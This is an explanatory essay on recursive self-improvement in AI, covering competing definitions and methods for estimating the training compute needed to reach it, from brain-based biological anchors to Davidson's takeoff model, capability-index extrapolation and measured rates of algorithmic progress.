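# Recursive self-improvement and the compute needed to reach it

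## What recursive self-improvement is, and what a compute bound on it means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process by which AI systems improve their successors. A company that has one model write the training code for the next already practises a weak form of it. In the strong forms, AI systems do all of the research, or progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or chips. A compute bound on RSI is the least compute that could produce a given form of it with the algorithms available at a given date. Published estimates differ by orders of magnitude, partly because people disagree about facts and partly because they are bounding different events that they all call RSI.

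The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the term. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. In his better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

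The first half of this is nearly true by definition, but the second half needs a further premise, that the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned the "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

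Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001 and 2008 and may have coined it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). He had in mind a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. In 2008 he described recursion as what happens when somebody hands an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms" (quoted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*). He expected this process either to flatline or to take off, and thought progress at a human pace very unlikely, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later repost of the essay.

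In today's version of recursive self-improvement, models help a company train a new model, largely from scratch. This matters a good deal for estimating compute, because each new model takes a whole training run, while a program that edits its own source code may need little more than the machine it runs on.

### One name, four events

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, found the term in such inconsistent use that they replaced it with four others.

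| Term | Definition in Cunningham and colleagues | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow | Nearly everything: most technologies qualify, and AI has for a long time |
| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether AI actually does the work: slow adoption or regulation may keep people in it |
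| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems suffice to speed up progress in AI capabilities with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | At what point the real process departs from the model |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a narrower definition. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines RSI as the point at which an AI system is "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", "given enough compute". It adds that nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable. The definition is close to automatability but sets no condition on cost. A system that built its successor at ten times the price of a human team would meet Anthropic's definition but not that of Cunningham and colleagues. Anthropic's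 definition also sets no condition on speed, so a system that took two years to build a slightly better successor autonomously would count.

Other definitions of RSI are much broader or much stricter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition, RSI has already begun. It may never happen under the stricter definition in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), which reserves the term for a system that "gets better at getting better" and in theory escapes diminishing returns.

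A forecast of "RSI by 2030" can't be judged true or false until its author says which form of RSI it means. Two forms are precise enough to be useful. Full automation means that AI does all of the research work. Self-sustaining acceleration requires only that AI systems be enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour or other outside inputs. Either can happen without the other. Progress can accelerate this way in a laboratory where a thousand people still work. Full automation can also arrive without acceleration, though seeing why takes a little arithmetic.

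### Full automation without acceleration

Suppose a laboratory has replaced every researcher with AI and has a fixed stock of chips. Each time the AI researchers double the efficiency of the algorithms, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. In this example, the first doubling takes 12 months. How long each later doubling takes depends on how fast the research gets harder.

If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, and the workforce has also doubled, every doubling takes 12 months. Growth is fully automated and exponential, but its rate stays constant. If each doubling takes three times as much work, the intervals run 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though it is fully automated. The intervals shrink only when the work per doubling grows more slowly than the workforce. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work, the intervals run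 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and on paper infinitely many doublings fit into 48 months, which is the intelligence explosion in the table.

The numbers are invented, but the fading case has a real counterpart. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more the gain is zero. A shortage of inputs can also stall the loop, for example when AI researchers have more ideas than they have chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues model the loop using elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity that a one per cent change in another causes). They name both diminishing returns and bottlenecks as reasons why Good's explosion might not follow.

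Yudkowsky classifies the positions in this debate by analogy with a nuclear pile, in which k is the average number of neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. When k is below one, the reaction dies down; in the first man-made critical pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. He calls the corresponding outcomes for AI fizzle, combustion and explosion. The case for a fizzle is that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. The case for an explosion is that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in cognition, and that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to speed up their own neurons. He offers the pile only as an illustration, and it does not establish the value of k for AI research.

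The arithmetic above also does not distinguish acceleration from explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a growth rule (capability rises at a rate proportional to its level times the logarithm of its level) under which capability outpaces every exponential but remains finite at every date. For capability to reach infinity in finite time, the time for one trip around the loop would have to shrink towards zero. The essay expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects literal infinity; the models describe a period of rapid growth that something eventually stops.

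### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Forecasters measure a training run by the total FLOP it uses. Running continuously, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about twelve days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Research uses these operations in three ways. Training compute is used to train one model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that test research ideas and do not produce a released model. Inference compute is used to run existing models, which in discussions of RSI mostly means running them as AI researchers.

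Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with half the compute doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues offer a simple measure, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Pretraining loss is roughly the error a model makes when it predicts the next piece of text. Algorithmic progress cut that training time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They add that a fuller measure would also consider what models can do.

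Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of a reference year has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP. This calculation assumes that an algorithmic improvement helps small and large models equally, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that past improvements have helped large models more.

In many economic models of RSI, AI systems become more efficient but not more intelligent, so a laboratory can run more AI researchers of the same quality on the same chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower limit on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

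Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its training compute and data. Forecasters can use them to extrapolate from completed training runs to runs that nobody can yet afford. The curves predict loss, but as Interconnects points out, nobody knows how much economic value a further fall in loss will bring.

A neural network's architecture is its design, including its layers, how they connect and what each one computes. According to Anthropic, all current frontier models use the Transformer family of architectures. A better architecture lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute, so forecasters count the improvement as a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

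Interpretability is research into how a trained network produces its outputs. It can affect compute needs indirectly, because researchers who know why a model fails may need fewer trial runs to repair it, or may see how to design a better one.

The usual measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. In comparisons from Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The slope they fit across models implies a gain of about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. No known score on the index marks the start of RSI, so a forecaster who uses it has to argue separately for a threshold.

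### Why the bound is a relation

A compute bound depends on the event, the kind of compute and the date of the algorithms. Changing any of these changes the number, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

Suppose a forecaster estimates that full automation would take 10²⁹ FLOP of training compute with 2026 algorithms (a made-up figure). If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, 2028 algorithms would need only a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the forecaster instead assumes 2026 algorithms but counts all the compute the project uses, and experiments take nine times as much as the final training run, the total is 10³⁰ FLOP. Two forecasters who agree on every fact could therefore publish estimates that differ by a factor of ninety.

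Depending on the event chosen, there may be no finite bound at all. This may be true of self-sustaining acceleration. In the fading laboratory described above, more chips would shorten every interval by the same proportion, so each would still be longer than the last. Full automation could also lack a finite bound, if the algorithms of the stated date cannot produce some necessary skill at any scale. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce the judgement needed to choose research problems. If they cannot, the bound with today's algorithms is infinite, and it would become finite once someone found the missing idea.

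If a laboratory achieved full automation with 10²⁸ FLOP, that would prove that the bound for that event and those algorithms is no higher. Failure with the same compute would be much weaker evidence that the bound is higher, because the laboratory might have trained on poor data or used its compute inefficiently. Until a laboratory achieves full automation, estimates of the minimum therefore have to rest on extrapolation and analogy.

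Compute bought with money needs to be counted separately from self-improvement, because otherwise a forecaster could mistake a larger budget for a stronger feedback loop. Yampolskiy excludes purchased compute from RSI altogether. On his view, a system that acquires more memory runs better but has not become better at improving itself, whereas a system that engineers a faster kind of memory has. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration makes a similar distinction by holding outside inputs fixed.

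Programmers call a program "compute-bound" when its speed depends on the processor, and AI researchers call research compute-bound when more chips would speed it up. That condition is a compute bottleneck, which limits the pace of work, whereas a compute bound is a minimum quantity of compute. A laboratory could have passed the bound for full automation years ago and still be compute-bound, because thousands of automated researchers are waiting for hardware.

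### What the "self" is

In the November 2026 essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. He argues that today's AI agents are many copies of one trained model, and that a closed loop of such copies resembles a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, because without variety from outside, the signal degenerates. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on the questions of human researchers' unpublished papers, and those researchers graded the agents. The agents managed the engineering, but they did poorly at deciding which hypotheses to test and did not start over when an approach had failed.

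Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that a system that repeatedly rewrites itself could replace most of its code, so it may no longer be the same system. He proposed thinking of self-improvement instead as one system creating a different system that is better at the same goals. Both full automation and self-sustaining acceleration fit this reading, since they concern successors and don't require the original system to persist. But both need a boundary that lists the people, chips and data that come from outside the loop. Salvaggio is right that much depends on where one draws it. An estimate will put the compute bound for full automation too low if it leaves human judgement outside the boundary while researchers still supply it.

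His factual claim is harder to answer. Training against automatically checkable answers has improved models at coding and mathematics, but that does not mean they have improved at choosing what to study. Interconnects partly agrees with him, arguing that similar agents working in parallel draw on the same pool of solutions. But one experiment with 2026 models cannot show that the weakness is permanent. That would take measurements on successive models, which for a compute bound should test whether research judgement improves with scale or needs a different kind of training.

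With the event and the boundary fixed, the estimate proceeds in this order:

1. Name the event: full automation or self-sustaining acceleration.
2. Estimate the training compute it needs with the algorithms of one date.
3. Correct for better architectures and training methods, and for what interpretability might add.
4. Add the experimental and inference compute that the research consumes.
5. Test whether the feedback loop would sustain itself.
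6. Check the result against measurements from inside the laboratories.
7. State probabilities, on questions that somebody can later resolve.

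## Estimating the training compute needed with the algorithms of a given date

In 2020, forecasters based their estimates of the training compute needed for full automation on the human brain, because nothing else had ever done the work to be automated. AI models are now good enough to extrapolate from as well, and the two approaches give very different estimates.

Most published estimates concern a larger event than full automation of AI research, either AI that can do every cognitive task in the economy or AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system that can do every cognitive task can also do AI research, so a sound estimate of the training compute it needs is an upper limit for full automation of AI research, which may need much less.

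### Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a second would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. The method he trusts most counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Each neuron fires about once every one to ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. If a computer uses 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

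This leaves out most of what happens inside a cell. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. The brain has other kinds of signalling, but he thinks they add little to the total because they are slower, less precise or rarer. As a cross-check, he scaled up from the retina, whose function computers can partly reproduce. The roboticist Hans Moravec had assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and his figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith takes the higher figures as weak evidence that his own range is too low, though those networks may use far more operations than necessary.

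Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that they require more than 10²¹. The minimum could be lower than his estimate. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few would do. His figure also covers only running a brain-like system, and assumes that somebody has already found the right software.

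Multiplying the compute needed to run a brain by the time a person takes to grow up and learn gives an estimate of the compute needed to train one. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, and 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 10²¹ that he thinks unlikely gives 10³⁰.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* used this kind of reasoning to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. She gave six estimates, which she called anchors, of the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the median for each anchor and the weight she gave it.

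| Anchor | What it takes as the measure | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, and feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 10³³ | 10% |
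| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to a million seconds (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after a million to a billion seconds (up to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

Cotra's lifetime anchor is far above the 10²⁴ calculated earlier. According to Epoch AI, she started with about 10²⁷ and raised it to 10²⁸ for two reasons. The first is that human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The second is that a low figure would have implied a good chance that training runs on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, were already enough for transformative AI, which they plainly weren't.

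Nearly two thirds of the weight goes to the neural network anchors, which do not correspond to any biological process.

1. Assume that the model performs about as many operations as a brain in each "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model that is three or four words.
2. Work out how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) a model of that size would have, from the ratio in existing networks.
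3. Use scaling laws to find how many data points a network with that many parameters needs.
4. Multiply by the horizon length, which is how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped.

The estimate depends most on the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to see whether a change made the model better. Each data point requires running the model for that long, whether a second or a month. Moving from the short horizon to the medium, or from the medium to the long, raises the compute requirement about 300-fold. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

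The evolution anchor is useful as a ceiling, though it looks absurd at first and treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm, with about 10²¹ alive at any time. According to *Simplified bio anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, nature's compute gives an upper bound if compute is the main bottleneck and laboratories are not much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. Cold Takes, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Cotra's method on similar grounds while accepting most of the criticisms of it. However, a ceiling of 10⁴¹ FLOP is little help in dating full automation, and the second condition is least likely to hold for the low anchors, where forecasters would most like to rely on it.

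Cotra forecast transformative AI around 2050, which now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes this mainly to her assumption about how fast algorithms would improve, and finds the anchors themselves reasonable. But it also reports that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the forecast. The forecast was therefore not a sensitive test of the anchors. A model with corrected growth rates can give a sensible date even if its compute requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

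The retrospective also rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but this confuses two kinds of horizon. The horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, are the lengths of tasks in human working time. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed in training to get a useful signal. A network that gets feedback on every word it predicts may still learn to carry out a task lasting hours, so the two horizons need not be close.

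### What GPT-4 and Grok 4 refute

Neither OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) nor xAI's Grok 4 (2025) could do AI research on its own, though public estimates put the training compute of both above the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, or 20 times the lifetime figure, and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, or 500 times.

If Carlsmith's best guess for the brain is right, this refutes the idea that the training methods of 2023 or 2025 learn as efficiently as a person does. A laboratory that spends 500 human lifetimes of computation without producing a system that can do a researcher's work is using a worse learning method, worse data or both. But at 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4 would have used only a fifth of a lifetime's computation and Grok 4 five lifetimes' worth.

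Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Grok 4's training run used far fewer raw operations, but if algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, the run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, and her median now looks too low as well. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent.

None of this weakens the claim that *some* learning method could produce a researcher with 10²⁴ FLOP. The evidence for that claim is people, and a large language model isn't evidence against it because it uses a different method.

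### Davidson's requirement and the last four-fifths of the work

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept Cotra's distribution for the training requirement and added an estimate of how much more compute it would take to get from AI that can do part of the work to AI that can do all of it. Its best guesses were that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10³² FLOP to train AI that can readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can do all of them. "Readily" means that companies would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

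His definition of "2020 algorithms" is worth copying. He imagines giving the experts of 2020 the larger quantity of compute and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. Without that time the bound would be meaningless, because nobody in 2020 knew how to design a run of 10³⁶ FLOP.

The gap between the two figures is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, and Davidson considers anything from one order to eight plausible. His evidence points to different sizes. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from a fifth of the tasks to all of them, a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. In people, a brain that is 10 per cent larger goes with roughly five more IQ points. Compounding that up to a brain ten times the size gives 120 points, which he thought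 would be enough for the same advance, and a network ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, or two orders of magnitude more.

Davidson himself calls this extrapolation heroic. One reason to distrust it is that AI systems' abilities can vary much more from one cognitive task to another than people's usually do. A system could therefore take over a fifth of the economy's tasks while still lacking something essential for the rest, which would make the gap larger than the comparison with brains suggests. But the gap could also be smaller, because companies that automate part of a job have to reorganise the work around whatever the AI can't do, and they may not find this worthwhile until AI is nearly good enough to do the whole job.

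The requirement should be somewhat lower for AI research. Davidson assumes that research on software and chips is a little easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI can do 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, it might already do 40 per cent of the tasks in that research.

*Takeoff speeds update*, a later reworking of Davidson's model, lowers the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP, close to what Davidson originally thought AI would need for a fifth of the work. It starts from the AI systems of late 2024 rather than from brains, putting them at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and assuming that they could automate 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Davidson estimated that going from 1 per cent to 20 per cent takes two orders of magnitude more compute, and that going from there to 100 per cent takes another four. Starting at 2.5 per cent therefore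 leaves a little over five orders of magnitude to full automation.

The 2.5 per cent looks like the weaker input, since it is hard to support with data according to the update, but the result depends far more on the gap in compute between 20 and 100 per cent. The evidence for the 2.5 per cent includes a test by METR in which the best models of late 2024 matched human researchers who had about four hours for a machine-learning task, though people improved much more than the models did when both had longer. Using 1 per cent instead raises the requirement only from 2 × 10³² to about 5 × 10³². Changing the gap from four orders of magnitude to one, the low end of Davidson's range, lowers the requirement to 2 × 10²⁹, and changing it to eight raises the requirement to 2 × 10³⁶. Starting from real models has removed most of the neuroscience from the estimate, but it still depends on a guess about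 how hard the last tasks are.

### Extrapolating from a capability index

A forecaster can avoid guessing at percentages of tasks by using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Take the models whose training compute outsiders know or can estimate, plot each score against the logarithm of that compute, and fit a straight line:

ECI = a + 6.5 × ln(C)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant. The slope, 6.5, is how many points the score rises when ln(C) rises by one. Multiplying compute by ten adds 2.3 to ln(C), so the score rises by 6.5 × 2.3, or about 15 points. Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. If better algorithms act like extra compute, the same slope applies to effective compute.

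The line implies that if full automation requires a score D points above that of the best current model, it takes 10^(D/15) times that model's effective compute. As an illustration, if D were 30, the bound would be 100 times that model's effective compute.

It is better to leave the answer as "a hundred times the best model of October 2026" than to convert it to FLOP. Developers do not publish the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026, and guessing it would add error without adding information. The example's bound would be 10²⁹ FLOP if that model took 10²⁷, or 5 × 10²⁹ if it took 5 × 10²⁷, but the multiple is the same in both cases. Naming the model also fixes the date of the algorithms, since a laboratory that kept using its methods would have to get the whole factor of 100 from chips and training time.

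The slope is uncertain, but the threshold is much more uncertain. Gaining 30 points would take about 400 times the effective compute with a slope of 5, and about 43 times with a slope of 8. With the estimated slope, lowering the threshold by 15 points gives a factor of 10, and raising it by 15 points gives a factor of 1,000. One way to choose a threshold is to compare it with the progress AI has already made. The 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 correspond to 12 times the effective compute at the estimated slope. If full automation is two more steps of that size away, reaching it would take a factor of about 140.

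This comparison also makes the older estimates easier to judge. In the reworked version of Davidson's model, full automation requires 200,000 times the effective compute of late-2024 systems. That is about 80 index points, or five times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Readers who have used both models and find that too far have a weak reason to think Davidson's gap is too wide for AI research. The reason is weak because the index is based on benchmarks, which don't test well whether a model can choose a good research problem.

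The slope itself could be too steep, which would make the bound too low, for two reasons. First, newer models tend to use both more compute and better algorithms, so a fit that doesn't separate the two will attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Second, models have also become more capable since 2024 by working for longer on each question, which uses more inference compute. A fit that includes such models but counts only their training compute will attribute that gain to training as well.

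The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets its threshold using a different index, METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that models can complete. The threshold is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group decides how long a task an automated coder would have to complete, then works out the effective compute needed to reach that length. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group expected serious recursive self-improvement to begin at a task length between a few weeks and a few months. A task length is easier to argue about than an index score, because people know what a month's work in a laboratory involves. But a system can pass this threshold while people still choose all the research questions, so the compute for an automated coder is at best a lower bound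 on the compute for full automation.

### How low could the bound lie?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes think the training compute needed could be far below any of these extrapolations. In *Foom and Doom* (2025), Byrnes expects a more brain-like learning method to replace large language models and to need little compute. Others think any method would need large scale.

Human learning is the main evidence for a low bound. A person becomes an AI researcher within about 10⁹ seconds, using a brain that probably takes no more than 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to match, and reads only a tiny fraction of the text used to train a frontier model. So a learning method exists that can produce a researcher with something like 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand of the chips in the previous section, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do that much computation in about twelve days. Carlsmith suggests that even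 less compute might be enough, because neurons are noisy and partly redundant, and because brains evolved under limits on volume and energy that engineers don't face.

One objection is that a baby does not start from nothing, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's wiring and learning rules. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is an attempt to estimate the compute that search used. Byrnes's side can reasonably reply that the search produced something small. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain much knowledge of the world, and most of what an adult knows must come from learning. The genome's size shows that the method can be compact, but a compact method may still be very hard to find, so we can infer almost nothing from its size about how many years or experiments researchers will need.

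As Astral Codex Ten retells it, Yudkowsky objected that Cotra tried to fit the future into a trend of steadily improving algorithms, when a change of paradigm might make her calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built a working aeroplane in 1900 by putting more resources into the methods of the day, but by 1920 building one was routine. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change had happened by 2026, since progress had come from scaling the existing approach and even the 2024 shift to models that spend longer thinking was too small to count. This is some evidence against a change of paradigm in the next year or two, but it doesn't indicate how much compute a new paradigm would need.

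Yampolskiy notes in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed to start recursive self-improvement, or the minimum size of a program that could start it. He guesses that it takes roughly human intelligence but doesn't rule out less. He also mentions an argument that human level may be too little, since human programmers have access to their own source code, DNA, and still can't work out how it makes them intelligent. This argument seems weak when applied to today's AI laboratories, because researchers wrote the training code for their models and can run it again with changes, while nobody can rerun a person's development with a different genome or upbringing.

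The history of AI is good evidence that the methods behind modern systems needed scale, but weaker evidence that all methods do. Epoch AI observes that many of these methods were decades old when they succeeded, and became competitive only once researchers had much more compute. Since 2010, measured growth in compute has also been far greater than measured growth in algorithmic efficiency. But researchers who could buy ten times more compute every few years had little reason to look for methods that didn't need it.

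A better argument for scale is that many companies have been able to do a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP for years, and none of them has produced an automated researcher with one. If a method needing so little compute were easy to find, somebody would probably have found it by now. So the low-compute view is only plausible if the method is hard to discover.

In that form, the claim doesn't contradict Davidson or the extrapolations. They estimate the bound for the algorithms of 2020 or 2026, while Yudkowsky and Byrnes mean the bound for algorithms that don't exist yet. A forecaster can accept 100 or 10,000 times the compute of today's best model as the bound for current methods and still put some probability on a discovery that lowers it to around 10²⁴. Trends in chips and spending help a lot in predicting when a laboratory will reach the higher bound, but very little in predicting the discovery,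 since the compute for it is already available.

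## Correcting for better architectures and training methods

A compute bound holds only for the algorithms of a given date, so an estimate for October 2026 has to be adjusted as algorithms improve. In the earlier example, full automation needs a hundred times the effective compute of the best current model. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a training run the size of that model's own will be enough after a little over four years. If they cut it to a tenth every year, it will be enough after two years. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, though they don't all measure the same thing.

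In the index formula used earlier, ECI = a + 6.5 × ln(C), a better method raises the constant a, so reaching any given score takes less compute. Raising a by 15 points cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten. This assumes that the slope stays at 6.5, which may well be wrong.

### How researchers measure a gain

Researchers usually measure the benefit of a single technique by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a network reaches a certain loss after 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with the technique and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP without it, the gain is 3. To measure the gain, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove one component from a training recipe, or replace it with an older version, and train again until the loss matches.

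Multiplying the gains of separate techniques overstates how much compute they save together. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an LSTM, the type of network that most language researchers used before the Transformer, and measured several later improvements. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a network with all of the improvements gained only a factor of 7.9.

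Nobody can ablate a whole field, so for the overall rate researchers borrow a method from economics. Economists estimate technical progress by working out how much growth extra labour and capital explain, and calling the rest technology. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation of this form to the models' loss on standard collections of text:

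L = (A / N^α) × e^(−r(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−s(Y − Y₀))

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates r and s describe how loss falls with publication year when size is held fixed, so they include every improvement that doesn't come from size. Converting these rates into compute gives an estimate that the amount needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3.

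A residual includes everything the equation doesn't explain. The equation can't separate better algorithms from better data, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Compute budgets grew over the same years, which makes it hard to tell whether models improved because of more compute or better software. The equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Anson Ho, the study's first author, calls this criticism potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He also gives a wider interval there, based on updated data, of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

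### Why the yearly estimates differ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score computed from the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale. To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, they first estimated how much compute alone raises the score, using families of models that one company had trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in ln(C), where C is compute. Scores at the frontier had also risen by 0.297 a year beyond what compute explained, which is the gain expected from multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

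Because the slope is in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The LLaMA 2 family's slope of 0.20 implies a factor of 4 a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 family's slope of 0.12 implies a factor of 20. When statistical error is also included, the range is 1 to 50.

A forecaster can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring progress in index units. The three families imply that better methods alone raise the frontier score by 0.26, 0.30 or 0.40 units a year. With compute held fixed, closing a gap of 0.6 units, a little more than the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, would take between 1.5 and 2.3 years. A flatter slope makes the compute bound larger, but it also makes algorithmic progress faster when measured in compute. The two errors largely cancel, but only if the forecaster uses the same slope for both.

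By February 2026, Ho's own best guess had risen to a factor of about 10 a year for all of training, including post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. His 80 per cent interval runs from 2 to 50, and he admits that his answer might change from day to day.

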